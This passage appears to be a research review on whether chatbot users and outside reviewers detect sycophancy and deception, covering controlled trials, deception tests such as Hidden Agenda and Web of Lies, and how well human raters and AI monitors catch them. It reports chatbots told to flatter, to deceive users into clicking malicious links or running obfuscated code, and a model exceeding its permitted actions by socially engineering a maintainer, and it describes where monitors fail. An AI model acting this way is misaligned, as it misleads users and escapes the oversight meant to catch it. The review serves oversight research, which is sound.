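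*Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (Main, 2004) treats strong suspicion of flattery after a purchase as a mistake, called the sinister attribution error. When people imagined being flattered before buying, they adjusted accurately for the salesperson's motive. When they imagined being flattered afterwards, they reacted more negatively than the situation warranted. Customers in a real shop distinguished less between flattery before and after the purchase, and responded mainly to whether they had been flattered at all.

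*Suspicious minds* (Ray, 2007) describes a study by Main and two colleagues of 102 people buying sunglasses at a kiosk. The clerk flattered some before they paid, flattered others afterwards, and only chatted with the rest. The customers then answered questions about how trustworthy the clerk was. Flattery made them distrustful even when the clerk had no obvious motive for it. These customers were targets in a real sale, so the result shows that a target's suspicion can be as indiscriminate as an onlooker's. Campbell and Kirmani could still be right that onlookers are warier, because the study did not compare customers with observers.

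An onlooker's dislike may also have little to do with the flatterer's honesty. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta (2013) studied how people react when someone else receives a compliment that appears sincere. In the four experiments described in PsyPost's *The price of envy* (2013), participants heard a salesperson praise another customer's sense of style. Those with time to think tended to form a good opinion of the salesperson. Gut reactions, which the researchers collected under time pressure, were much more negative. They were as negative as reactions to flattery that participants had good reason to think insincere.

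The researchers attribute this to envy. Participants felt more envy when the flattered customer was a student at their own university, and envy also made them more likely to choose an expensive, stylish pair of jeans over a cheaper standard pair. A gut reaction that is equally hostile to sincere and insincere praise has no sensitivity to the difference, even if it is often right about manipulative salespeople.

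Time to think therefore made these onlookers kinder, whereas Campbell and Kirmani link free attention with greater suspicion. The two findings are compatible if free attention lets people consider the circumstances, whether they excuse a person's behavior or not. The students who watched the anxious woman with their attention free made allowances for her when the topics were embarrassing and judged her more anxious when they were not. *Beyond Skepticism*, a set of four studies, similarly found that using persuasion knowledge can make a persuader more credible. Most studies find that it lowers people's opinion of marketers, although *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, notes that the results vary considerably.

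Envy is probably a minor problem for people who review AI conversations, because they read strangers' chats and have little reason to compare themselves with someone whose business plan a chatbot has praised. Cynicism is a more likely problem, since a reviewer who has seen a lot of empty praise may start to flag deserved praise too.

### Whether conversational load carries over to text chat

These experiments used silent video, recorded speech, a leaflet and shops rather than text chats, so applying their findings to chatbots is an inference.

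Text removes much of the mental load of talking face to face. The user doesn't have to control their expression, wait for a chance to speak or remember what the other party said. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of someone who rehearses a remark while the other person is still talking, and so has less attention for what that person is doing. A chatbot's reply stays on the screen, so Dana can read it to the end and think about it before replying. If load were the only difference between her and the reviewer, a patient user should judge about as well as a reviewer.

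Experiments in which targets and onlookers both only read give some support for this. Cavazza and Guidetti, in *Captatio Benevolentiae*, gave 63 Italian students a speech by a fictitious candidate in a university election. In one version the candidate praised students in the reader's own department, in another he praised philosophy students, and in a third he praised nobody. The students then rated how manipulative and hypocritical the speech was. Those who read praise of another department were no more suspicious than those who read praise of their own. In a second experiment, the candidate addressed either university students or farmers. Flattery again improved opinions of him among both onlookers and targets, and suspicion did not account for the effect. But the flattery was mild, only a single sentence praising a whole group, so it may have given onlookers little reason for suspicion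 and targets little pleasure.

Users in a text chat can still be under other cognitive loads. Students who expected to give a speech were affected before they had begun to write it, so being able to reply later doesn't necessarily free a user's attention now. Users absorbed in a task also read each reply for how it helps with the task. Someone fixing a spreadsheet wants to know whether the formula runs, and may have no attention left to consider why the assistant keeps recommending a paid add-on. Gilbert and Osborne also count worrying about an upcoming event as a load, which would include Dana's worry about her roof. The testers who found Smith and colleagues' panel of tactics overwhelming were also using a text chat.

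Whether a pause helps depends on what the user does during it. Gilbert and Osborne had students watch the anxious woman while holding the number in memory, then let them forget the number. After five minutes of writing about what kind of person she was, they had fully corrected their impression of her. In another experiment, students who used the free time to imagine how she would behave in six situations, such as arriving at a party where she knew nobody, also corrected their impression. Students who imagined themselves in those situations did not, although they remembered what she had been discussing.

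A user who stops to think about their own problem is in much the same position as that last group. Dana could spend ten minutes considering whether £4,000 would leave enough for the roof and be no more likely to ask what the site gained from her choice.

Scrolling back may not fully correct a first impression, because that impression may already have coloured how the user read everything after it. In a further experiment, all the students were kept busy while they watched the woman discuss embarrassing topics, and they later heard her answer dull interview questions, such as what she was studying. Students who wrote about her before the interview then rated her anxiety at 6.8, close to the midpoint of the scale. Those who never wrote about her rated it at 11.3, and those who wrote only after the interview rated it at 9.3, so thinking about her late undid only part of the error. A final experiment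 helped to explain why. Students who had not yet corrected their first impression heard anxiety in her voice during the interview, while people who had never seen the video heard very little. By analogy, if Dana decides early that the assistant is a helpful expert, she may read its vague answer about fees as tact, and rereading the opening compliments will not necessarily make her reconsider that answer.

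Text chatbots also give users no voice or gesture, cues that can help a busy listener judge a liar. Gilbert and colleagues report that people under mental load sometimes judge liars better, because they take in less of the misleading words and rely more on those cues.

Flattery that appeals to self-regard can work without a conversation. Readers of the store's leaflet had nobody to answer, and its praise still influenced them. A patient, undistracted user could reread a flattering reply and enjoy it each time.

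Reviewers are also under mental load. Gilbert and colleagues suspect that even passive observers are usually a little busy, for example with an uncomfortable chair or an exam the next day, and a reviewer who has to read two hundred chats in a shift is busier than that. To measure how much of the mental load of taking part in a conversation remains when the conversation is in text, an experimenter could show the same unfinished chats to people who have to write the next message and people who don't. Some of the chats would have a hidden aim behind them, and the experimenter would ask both groups whether the assistant has an aim of its own.

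## Sycophantic chatbots: what users notice in controlled trials

Most controlled trials of sycophantic chatbots measure how much people like and trust the chatbot, but few measure whether people noticed it agreeing with them too readily. An overseer who sees only a high rating cannot tell whether the user missed the sycophancy altogether or noticed how supportive the chatbot was and mistook that for good advice.

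### Conversations about real conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one of them, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as one about excluding somebody, and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers ran two versions of the chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructing one to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do.

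People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its replies 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale than the other group rated the disapproving version's. They reported 8% more trust in its competence and 9% more in its integrity, and said they were more likely to use it again. They also rated themselves about one point more in the right in the conflict, and were less willing to apologise or make amends.

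Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people mentioned objectivity about equally often whichever chatbot they had used, so these mentions distinguish the two chatbots with a sensitivity (d') of about zero. But participants volunteered these remarks in a written reflection, and some who never mentioned objectivity may have had doubts that nobody asked about.

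The ratings are also hard to interpret because nobody knows which participants had behaved badly. One version of the chatbot was set to agree and the other to disapprove, whatever participants described, and the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants had probably acted reasonably, in which case the agreeable chatbot was right and the disapproving one was unfair. The experiment shows that people reward agreement, but not how often they failed to notice unwarranted agreement. It also had no neutral version; the researchers had found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

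### Readers who took the user's side

The other two experiments had firmer ground truth. They used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other members judge who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose four posts where the forum had condemned the poster and GPT-4o had defended them. In the first of these experiments, 804 people each read one post and one reply, which either defended the poster or followed the forum's criticism.

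These readers had some of an auditor's advantages, since they had no conversation to keep going and no quarrel of their own at stake. They still rated the quality of the reply that excused bad behaviour 0.64 points higher than that of the critical reply, so distance from the conversation was not enough to expose the sycophancy. In the second experiment, with 801 people, the difference was 0.90 points. Both differences are larger than the 0.46 points in the live chats, but this does not show that readers are easier to please than users, because the disputes and replies were too different.

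However, the researchers had told the readers to imagine that they had written the post, and the readers had to write a message to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had seen the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in that message, compared with 50% of those who had seen the sycophantic one. So the readers didn't have the mental load of holding a conversation, but they had taken on some of the user's involvement, much like Gilbert and Osborne's students who imagined themselves in the situations and never corrected their first impression. An auditor who reads a stranger's chat to check the chatbot has a different task, and these experiments provide little evidence of how well that auditor would do.

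The second experiment also varied whether readers believed that a person or an AI had written the reply. Readers trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies 0.64 points lower, but the sycophantic reply swayed their view of the dispute just as much as when they believed a person had written it. The effect was strongest among readers who thought the adviser was objective.

### What users say when someone asks

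*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) asked users directly about differences between two chatbots. In the study, 24 undergraduates each repaired two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one. Each program had four planted errors. The chatbots behaved much alike when a student's question contained no mistake. When a student had the wrong idea about the fault, the sycophantic chatbot tended to endorse it and the other tended to correct it.

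Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program's performance with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. Yet they rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. In interviews afterwards, the researchers asked what differences the students had noticed, without suggesting that there were any. Twelve had noticed none, five mentioned unrelated features such as formatting or depth of explanation, and seven described something close to sycophancy, such as a chatbot that validated their ideas or offered no alternatives.

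Many students attributed any difference to their own prompting. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. Even a student who noticed that it "just validated my ideas" said the prompt might have been the cause.

This mistake was reasonable because the two programs had different faults, the students asked different questions about them, and chatbots do respond to wording. A user can hardly separate a chatbot's habits from the effect of their own questions in one conversation, but a reviewer who reads many users' chats can, because the habits recur however people phrase things.

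The students also struggled to judge the advice because the chatbot was sycophantic mainly when they were wrong, and they didn't know they were wrong. One said that false information is easy to spot in a familiar field, but that they couldn't spot it in this task. Another said that being absorbed in the problem made the two chatbots seem the same, which fits the cognitive load explanation. When asked about chatbots they used in daily life, half of the students recalled them giving inconsistent answers in order to agree, but knowing about sycophancy in general did not solve the problem.

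Students rated the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives and felt they had improved the program more with its help. They sensed how well the work had gone but mostly did not attribute this to how agreeable the chatbot was.

Because the study had only 24 students, the true share who would notice sycophancy in this task could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. Bo and colleagues also had no group that used the same chatbot twice. Some people in such a group would probably have described one of the two identical chatbots as more agreeable, and their share would have given a false-alarm rate.

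In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of direct question. Their 266 participants either read a statement on a controversial topic or debated it with a chatbot, one version of which had personal information about them. The participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbots' positions moved towards theirs, especially the personalised chatbot's. In the closing survey, participants rated on a nine-point scale how sycophantic, or "overly agreeable", the replies had been. They also rated how close the AI's position had been to their own at the start and at the end.

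The researchers measured the chatbot's drift separately, so they can check users' impressions of drift against it. Asking users only at the end also avoids warning them during the chat. But a chatbot that changes its position in a debate may be responding to a good argument, so movement towards the user is weaker evidence of sycophancy than a wrong answer about a faulty program.

### Trials in which users did perceive a difference

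Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one model. An "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be sycophantic, one mildly and the other strongly, and a default version had no such instructions. In one experiment, 200 people each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard.

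People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, and trusted it less than the default. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. Users noticed a difference, but saw it as a fault in the more accurate chatbot. The researchers note that their instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

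Participants' ratings did not differ detectably between the default version and the sycophantic ones. After statistical adjustment, the strongly sycophantic version scored only 0.03 points above the default for respect and 0.12 points below it for satisfaction. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. But in automated tests where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the default version ended up with the right answer 59.6% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version. Participants had little chance to see this difference, because policy questions have no established correct answers.

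*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that users can tell a validating chatbot from a neutral one. For the neutral version, a second AI step removed any leftover affirming language from the replies. In one study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two versions and then rated the support they had received. Ratings of "esteem support", meaning validation and recognition of the user's strengths, were 0.73 standard deviations higher for the sycophantic version. Ratings of practical advice and new perspectives differed by only 0.07 standard deviations.

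Their longer study lasted three weeks. Those who used a chatbot had 12 conversations each, mostly about questionable things they were doing or considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Their ratings of how much the chatbot had validated and challenged them confirmed that the versions differed as intended. People kept finding the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one, and felt better understood by it as the weeks went on.

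Another 500 people tried three unlabelled versions in turn, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic version. They were more likely to say that their choice had understood them best, while those who picked the challenging version were more likely to say that it had given the most objective advice. These users could tell the styles apart well enough to give sensible reasons for preferring one.

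### Spoken conversations

The trials so far used text, but Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The researchers assigned the model one side, the other side, or no position. They had a second AI model code each of the 452 transcripts as sycophantic if the chatbot had reinforced the user's opinion and avoided any real challenge. It coded 98% of the conversations without an assigned position as sycophantic, and 87% of those with one.

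The speakers rated how much the chatbot seemed to agree with them, how the conversation made them feel and how persuasive it was, but they were not asked whether it was sycophantic. All three ratings were higher when the coder had found sycophancy. The ratings therefore contained some information about the chatbot's behaviour, but an overseer would have needed to look for high ratings rather than low ones.

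The transcripts also showed evasion that users' ratings only partly reflected. When the chatbot argued that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the stated reasons of only 24.5% of the users who disagreed, compared with 82.7% when it argued the opposite. It also changed the subject in 55% of the "too far" conversations, at least twice the rate in the others. Users in the "too far" group found the chatbot no less persuasive, but they felt less agreement and less positive about the conversation than users whose chatbot had no assigned position.

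This comes close to comparing users with an auditor, but the two answered different questions. Only about 40 of the 452 transcripts were coded as free of sycophancy, which also leaves little to compare. The researchers acknowledge that nearly every conversation may have been sycophantic, or that their coding scheme may not have distinguished well between sycophantic conversations and others.

Sycophancy might be harder to notice in speech than in text, because speech brings back much of the mental load that text removes. An auditor reading a transcript avoids that load but can't hear warmth or hesitation in the voice. Frantzi and colleagues had no text group, so their experiment cannot show whether people notice less when they talk to a chatbot aloud. Comparing their results with those of the text trials would not settle this either, because the topics and questions differed.

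### Outside readers and the same conversations

In the two main studies of *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 586 people each read one conversation between someone else and a chatbot, without being asked to take the user's place. The chatbot had been instructed either to flatter and agree or to challenge. The readers rated it on eight statements, such as whether it had shown excessive flattery or questioned the user's assumptions. On a five-point scale, the flattering chatbots averaged 4.09 and the challenging ones 2.70 in the first study, and 3.94 and 2.92 in the second. Three AI models rated 838 such conversations and separated the two kinds even more sharply.

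The table compares these results with those of the users' trials. Each figure is the difference between the two chatbots' average ratings, in standard deviations, and is positive when the sycophantic one was rated higher. The figure for Cheng and colleagues is an estimate from their published confidence interval.

| Who judged | Source | What they rated | Chatbots compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
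| Users | Cheng and colleagues | Quality of the replies | Approving and disapproving | 0.3 |
| Users | Ibrahim and colleagues | Practical advice and new perspectives | Sycophantic and neutral | 0.07 |
| Users | Ibrahim and colleagues | Validation and recognition | Sycophantic and neutral | 0.73 |
| Outside readers | Rehani and colleagues | Sycophancy, on eight statements | Flattering and challenging | 1.6 to 2.3 |
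| AI raters | Rehani and colleagues | Sycophancy, on eight statements | Flattering and challenging | 4.5 to 5.1 |

The outside readers answered questions that described the behaviour itself, and they saw chatbots with opposite instructions, so the results don't show that outside readers are several times better than users at detecting sycophancy. A user who has spent ten minutes arguing with a challenging chatbot could probably also report that it had questioned their assumptions.

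Outside readers who saw more fawning and flattery from the chatbot trusted it less, but those who saw more enthusiasm trusted it more. The amount of uncritical agreement they saw had almost no relation to their trust in the chatbot or their willingness to use it. A general approval rating would therefore be a poor detector of sycophancy, even from people with no stake in the conversation.

None of these trials had users and outside readers answer the same question about the same sycophantic conversations. Rehani and colleagues leave that comparison to future work, but they suspect that sycophancy is harder for its recipient to see, because people who think their own ideas make sense will find agreement appropriate. This is plausible and fits what the students said about their faulty programs, but these trials do not test it.

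### Why users notice in some trials and not in others

Whether users notice a difference in sycophancy depends partly on its size. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the objective version validated users in 50% of its replies, the default version in 78% and both sycophantic versions in 94%. Users' ratings reflected the larger gap, between the objective version and the default, but not the smaller one, between the default and the sycophantic versions. People who are used to ordinary chatbots may take a lot of validation as normal and notice only when it is missing. If so, users are more likely to complain when a chatbot becomes blunter than when it becomes somewhat more flattering. A very large increase in flattery could still attract complaints, as happened with one release of GPT-4o.

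Comparing chatbots also helps users notice sycophancy, provided that little else changes. The students with the faulty programs used two chatbots, but on different problems, so they could blame their questions. The people who chose between three styles took the same personal situation to each within a few minutes, so the chatbot was the obvious explanation for any difference. Most users in the other trials used only one version. Outside an experiment, a user can test a chatbot's consistency by asking again with the opposite opinion, but has to suspect something first.

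The wording of the question matters at least as much. Ibrahim and colleagues asked the same people about the same conversations they had just had, and found a clear gap in answers about validation but almost none in answers about the substance of the advice. Users seem to report less in response to open questions. The students were asked only to describe differences, and most described none related to agreement. A feedback form with the question "Did the assistant challenge anything you said?" would probably reveal more about sycophancy than one with a score out of five.

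Such a form would still collect reports of validation, which is sycophantic only when the facts don't support it. A user who behaved well in a quarrel and one who behaved badly could both truthfully answer that the chatbot took their side. Someone has to judge the quarrel itself to tell which answer indicates sycophancy, and the user is often the person least able to do that.

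## Chatbot deceptions read again by outsiders

Deception is easier to score than sycophancy because researchers can instruct a chatbot to deceive and then know which conversations to label deceptive. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Mary Phuong et al., 2024) describes two tests in which Google DeepMind did this. The chatbots are now old, but outside readers have since judged some of the conversations.

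In the test called Hidden Agenda, people talked with a seemingly helpful tutor that was secretly instructed to get them to click a suspicious link, find the email address of a paper's author, or run obfuscated code (code written to hide its purpose) in their web browser. In Web of Lies, people answered a factual question and said how confident they were. They then talked with an assistant that was either honest or instructed to argue for a wrong answer, and answered the question again.

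Both tests measured whether people did what the tutor was steering them toward or lost confidence in a correct answer, not whether they noticed the manipulation. Someone might suspect manipulation and still run the code out of curiosity.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave outside raters 200 transcripts based on these tests, 100 from each. The raters came from a group of 420 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They had some experience of evaluating AI but were not specialists. They answered yes or no to the question "Is the AI assistant's behavior suspicious?" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. At least three people judged each transcript. They could search the web and averaged about three minutes per item across all the study's tasks. The researchers also gave each transcript to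 GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, 20 times and took its most common answer.

The raters had most of an auditor's advantages, including a question that told them what to look for. But the researchers removed the chatbots' instructions and written reasoning from the transcripts, because the reasoning made deception too easy for both people and AI to spot. A company that reviews its own chatbot may have the chatbot's written reasoning, so its reviewers could do better than these raters, at least while the chatbot writes its reasoning honestly.

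### A two-thirds head start

The scores below cover 60 transcripts from each test because the researchers used the other 40 to tune their methods. The top row is an exception and covers all 100 from each test, of which 64 were deceptive in Hidden Agenda and 67 in Web of Lies.

| Who answered | Hidden Agenda | Web of Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who always says "yes" | 64% | 67% |
| Individual raters | 77.8% | 73.3% |
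| Majority vote of raters | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.7% | 81.7% |

A rater who always answered "yes" would be right about two-thirds of the time. The majority vote clearly beat that on Hidden Agenda, where it was right on 50 of 60 transcripts, with a plausible range for the true rate of about 72% to 91%. On Web of Lies it was right on 44 of 60, and the plausible range of 61% to 83% includes two-thirds, so it may have done no better than always answering "yes".

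Even a score well above two-thirds can come from very different detectors. On a set with the same mix as Web of Lies, raters would score about 73% if they flagged 90% of the dishonest conversations and 60% of the honest ones, or if they flagged 65% and 10%. Sensitivity (d') would be about 1.0 for the first group and 1.7 for the second. An overseer would much prefer the second group, because the first would send reviewers many false alarms.

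GPT-5-mini was right on five more Web of Lies transcripts than the raters were. The published percentages imply that only the model was right on 12 transcripts and only the raters were right on 7. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 36% of the time.

Majority voting did not improve accuracy on Web of Lies, although three raters who are each right 73.3% of the time would reach about 82% by voting if their errors were unrelated. The raters therefore probably tended to go wrong on the same transcripts, as they would if few of them knew the fact in question or managed to look it up. Voting did help on Hidden Agenda, but a user judges alone, so the individual raters' accuracy of 77.8% is the fairer comparison with a single user.

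### Only the deceptions that worked

The raters recognised many deceptions that had fooled their targets, but the way Xu and colleagues chose the transcripts guaranteed that result. The scores therefore don't prove that outsiders catch what participants miss.

The researchers labelled a Hidden Agenda transcript deceptive if the participant had done what the tutor wanted. They labelled a Web of Lies transcript deceptive if the participant had talked with a dishonest assistant and then either switched from the correct answer to a wrong one or lost more than 20 percent of their confidence in the correct one. They left out conversations in which the deception failed. The proportions of 64% and 67% therefore reflect how the researchers chose the transcripts and don't measure how often the chatbots deceived people.

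Under a rule like this, Dana's chat with the savings assistant would count as deceptive because she moved £4,000 into the fund. If she had seen through the same sales pitch and left her money where it was, the study would have excluded the chat and lost the evidence that she had detected the deception.

Testing outside readers only on deceptions that users missed makes the readers look better than the users, even if both are equally good detectors. Suppose 200 people each talk to a dishonest assistant, and users and readers each notice half of the deceptions, independently of each other. A researcher gives the readers only the 100 conversations in which the user noticed nothing. The readers notice 50 of these deceptions, while the users, by definition, noticed none. If users and readers tend to miss the same deceptions, the readers will notice fewer than 50, but they still cannot do worse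 than the users. If the researcher instead kept only the conversations that the readers had got wrong, the users would look better.

The real sets are less clear-cut than this because the labels record what participants did or believed, and some participants may have noticed the deception anyway. Web of Lies counts a participant as deceived if their confidence in the correct answer fell from 90% to 60%. That participant still favored the correct answer and may have found the assistant oddly insistent. It can also be reasonable to become less sure after hearing an argument for the other side.

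Selection may also have affected the raters' scores, but the direction is unclear. Deceptions that work are probably smoother than those that fail, which would make them harder to spot. The set also leaves out most of the conversations in which a user objected or refused, and an objection is a strong hint to later readers. On the other hand, a successful deception leaves a complete record. The reader sees the tutor lead up to the link, suggest it and perhaps press the point, whereas a user who loses interest early may never reach the suspicious part. Some participants may also have been inattentive, in which case the lies that fooled them need not have been very good.

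The innocent transcripts, used as controls, were real conversations with honest assistants for Web of Lies but were partly generated for Hidden Agenda. For Hidden Agenda, the researchers kept the first three turns of a conversation, before any deception had occurred, and had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, write the next 7 to 12 exchanges, including the user's side. This kept the length and structure similar to those of the deceptive transcripts. But raters may have been able to tell a real person's messages from generated ones, and nothing in the procedure gave the innocent tutor a reason to recommend a link or code. Real tutors do recommend links, so a rater who treated every link as suspicious could do well on this set and badly on ordinary tutoring sessions.

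The simulated controls also had no participant after the third turn, so researchers cannot count participants' false alarms. For Hidden Agenda, the set therefore provides neither a fair hit rate for participants nor any false-alarm rate.

Despite these problems, the study can still serve its purpose, which was to test whether people and AI detect more together than either does alone. Both judged the same transcripts, so the selection affects that comparison less. A study comparing users with outside readers would have to ask both groups the same question, classify conversations by what the assistant had been told to do, keep the failed deceptions, and include honest tutors who sometimes send people to a website.

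### What people and the model missed

On Hidden Agenda, the raters and GPT-5-mini were about equally accurate but disagreed about which transcripts were suspicious. Both were right on 43 of the 60 transcripts, only the raters on 7, only the model on 6, and neither on 4. On Web of Lies, both were right on 37 of the 60 and neither on 4. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 56 of the 60 transcripts in each set, or 93.3%.

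According to Xu and colleagues, when people and the model disagreed on Hidden Agenda, people caught social engineering that the model missed, such as the tutor steering the conversation towards getting a researcher's email address. The model caught technical threats that people missed, such as a suspicious link presented as a learning resource. Anyone who has been pestered by a scammer will find a request for an email address odd, but many people lack the knowledge to judge a link or a line of code. On Web of Lies, people did best when the lie concerned a well-known fact.

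This also gives some idea of the raters' false alarms. If the six transcripts that only the model got right all contained technical threats, then six of the raters' ten errors were missed deceptions and at most four were false alarms. In that case, if the 60 transcripts had the same mix as the full set, the majority vote had a d' of at least about 1.9, far above the 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found for people judging ordinary lies. Voting explains some of the difference, and the lack of anything suspicious in the controls may explain some too.

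Xu and colleagues suggest sending technical threats to AI reviewers and social manipulation to people. The suggestion is sensible, but it rests on about 13 transcripts that the researchers sorted after they knew who had been right. Real attempts may also combine technical threats with social manipulation. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident in summer 2026 in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its permitted actions. Its actions included using social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. An overseer would want both AI and human reviewers to look at that exchange.

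There is some evidence that an AI reviewer can help people notice what they have missed. In a further experiment, raters saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. The question had only two possible answers, so raters were in effect reading a short case for each. The researchers tried this only on the transcripts where the model had been least confident. On the seven Hidden Agenda transcripts that counted towards the results, the majority vote was right on four without help and on all seven with it. On the four from Web of Lies, it was right on all of them with and without help.

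In the cases where the suggestions helped people judge deception, the assistant had been deceptive, and people who had dismissed its behaviour as harmless changed their minds. Seven transcripts are too few to measure the benefit, and the study's other tasks show a drawback, since people still adopted one of the model's suggestions 61% of the time when the model was wrong.

### Why confidence was no guide

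An overseer with limited time for human review might have an AI model judge every conversation and send human reviewers only those it judges with low confidence. This works only if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

Xu and colleagues tested 39 measures of GPT-5-mini's confidence, including its own stated confidence and how often it gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. They scored each measure by how often it gave a randomly chosen correct verdict more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect measure would score 1, and a coin toss would score 0.5. The highest score was 0.81 across a sample of all the study's tasks and 0.52 on the deception transcripts.

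That figure also covers a third set of transcripts, from a different kind of task, on which the model was often wrong but highly confident. Xu and colleagues identify that set as the main reason for the result, so the model's confidence may have been somewhat more informative on the transcripts of the tutor and the lying assistant. On those two tests, its average confidence was reasonably close to its average accuracy. But this would also be true of a model that got 80% of transcripts right and reported 80% confidence on every one, and its confidence would not help identify the 20% it got wrong.

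Using confidence to choose between the model's answer and the unaided majority vote did not improve accuracy on either test. Accuracy stayed at the model's own 81.7%, well below the possible 93.3%.

Recalibration, which adjusts stated confidence to match past accuracy, cannot separate right verdicts from wrong ones given with the same confidence. It can lower an overconfident 95% to a more accurate 80%, but it will lower it for right and wrong verdicts alike.

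Another experiment suggests how a model can be confident and still miss a deception. The researchers had GPT-5-mini break each question into smaller ones, answer those it was confident about and leave the rest to people. In one Hidden Agenda conversation, the tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model produced ten subtasks on topics such as removing weeds and keeping cats away, but none on whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. It did check the false claim in Web of Lies, but the questions it passed to people were about sources and alternative motives, not whether the assistant was deceiving anyone. The final judgments were wrong for all 11 transcripts from the two tests.

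The confidence scores came from asking the model directly about suspicious behaviour, so this lapse does not fully explain them. But high confidence in judging good advice about weeds is not evidence that the link is safe. People absorbed in a task can make the same mistake, and most of the students who debugged programs with a sycophantic chatbot did. Xu and colleagues propose that a human or AI reviewer go through a conversation in order and ask whether each part seems suspicious.

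### Participants with a reason to be on guard

Participants in Hidden Agenda thought they were there for a lesson. In games, by contrast, researchers can warn players that someone may be deceiving them and give them a reason to care about it.

In her talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen (2025) described experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In these experiments, 16,000 people played social deduction games, where players try to work out what others are hiding. The players had an incentive not to share information if their conversation partner was an AI. Gausen reports that AI systems were "superhuman" at getting secret information out of the players.

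The incentive gave players who recognised the AI a reason to keep quiet, so this is better evidence about noticing than a clicked link would be. It still measures what players revealed, and some may have suspected an AI and taken the risk. The finding also compares AI deceivers with human ones, not players with people who read the conversation later. Outside readers could judge these games too, but they would need to see games in which players kept their secrets as well as games in which they revealed them.

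Research on scams has a similar gap. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes a simulated "pig-butchering" scam, in which a scammer gains a target's trust before exploiting it. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human operators and were more likely to follow its request. These results show how well the deception worked, but not what participants suspected.

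Users may not give reliable answers when asked afterwards whether a chatbot deceived them. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of AI in romance scams, participants rated their agreement that they had been convinced their partner was human only after learning which partner was the AI. Hindsight could have biased their answers in either direction. Some might claim to have known all along, and others might exaggerate how thoroughly the chatbot had fooled them to excuse the mistake.

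In the game *RogueAI* (2026), players question AI agents and try to identify the deceptive one. The game avoids selecting on success because each agent's instructions determine whether it is deceptive, regardless of what the player concludes. In a three-day public trial in Italian, with 415 completed sessions, players identified the deceptive agent 56.6% of the time. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, identified it 75.6% of the time from surface features of the answers.

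So even players who were looking for deception missed evidence in the text. But the formula is a poor stand-in for a human reviewer. Researchers fit such a formula to examples with known answers, and the players had no comparable training. People reading the finished games might have looked for the same misleading signs as the players.

The written record can also leave out things that participants know. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), a study of middle-school pupils playing a live social deduction game, AI models read the record of each round and tried to tell human players from AI players. They did better than chance but much worse than the human players. The researchers attribute part of this gap to signals of physical presence that the text did not capture.

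## Chatbots with hidden goals: user awareness, belief change and transcripts

Xu and colleagues' outside raters could often tell that a chatbot had behaved suspiciously. It is harder to tell from a transcript whether the chatbot changed the user's mind. An overseer trying to find the users a manipulative chatbot has influenced needs to know this too, because users may resist a blatant attempt and be swayed by a subtle one.

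### Predicting belief change from the record

Shen and colleagues built a dataset called PUPPET from conversations between 1,035 participants and GPT-4o. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with the chatbot for five to ten rounds. In four of the six versions, the chatbot had a hidden incentive and some manipulative tactics it could use. The incentive was either harmful, such as pushing risky investments, or prosocial, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. In the other two, the chatbot was neutral. Before and after the chat, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed a related statement, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk.

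The ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction. Harmful incentives roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief.

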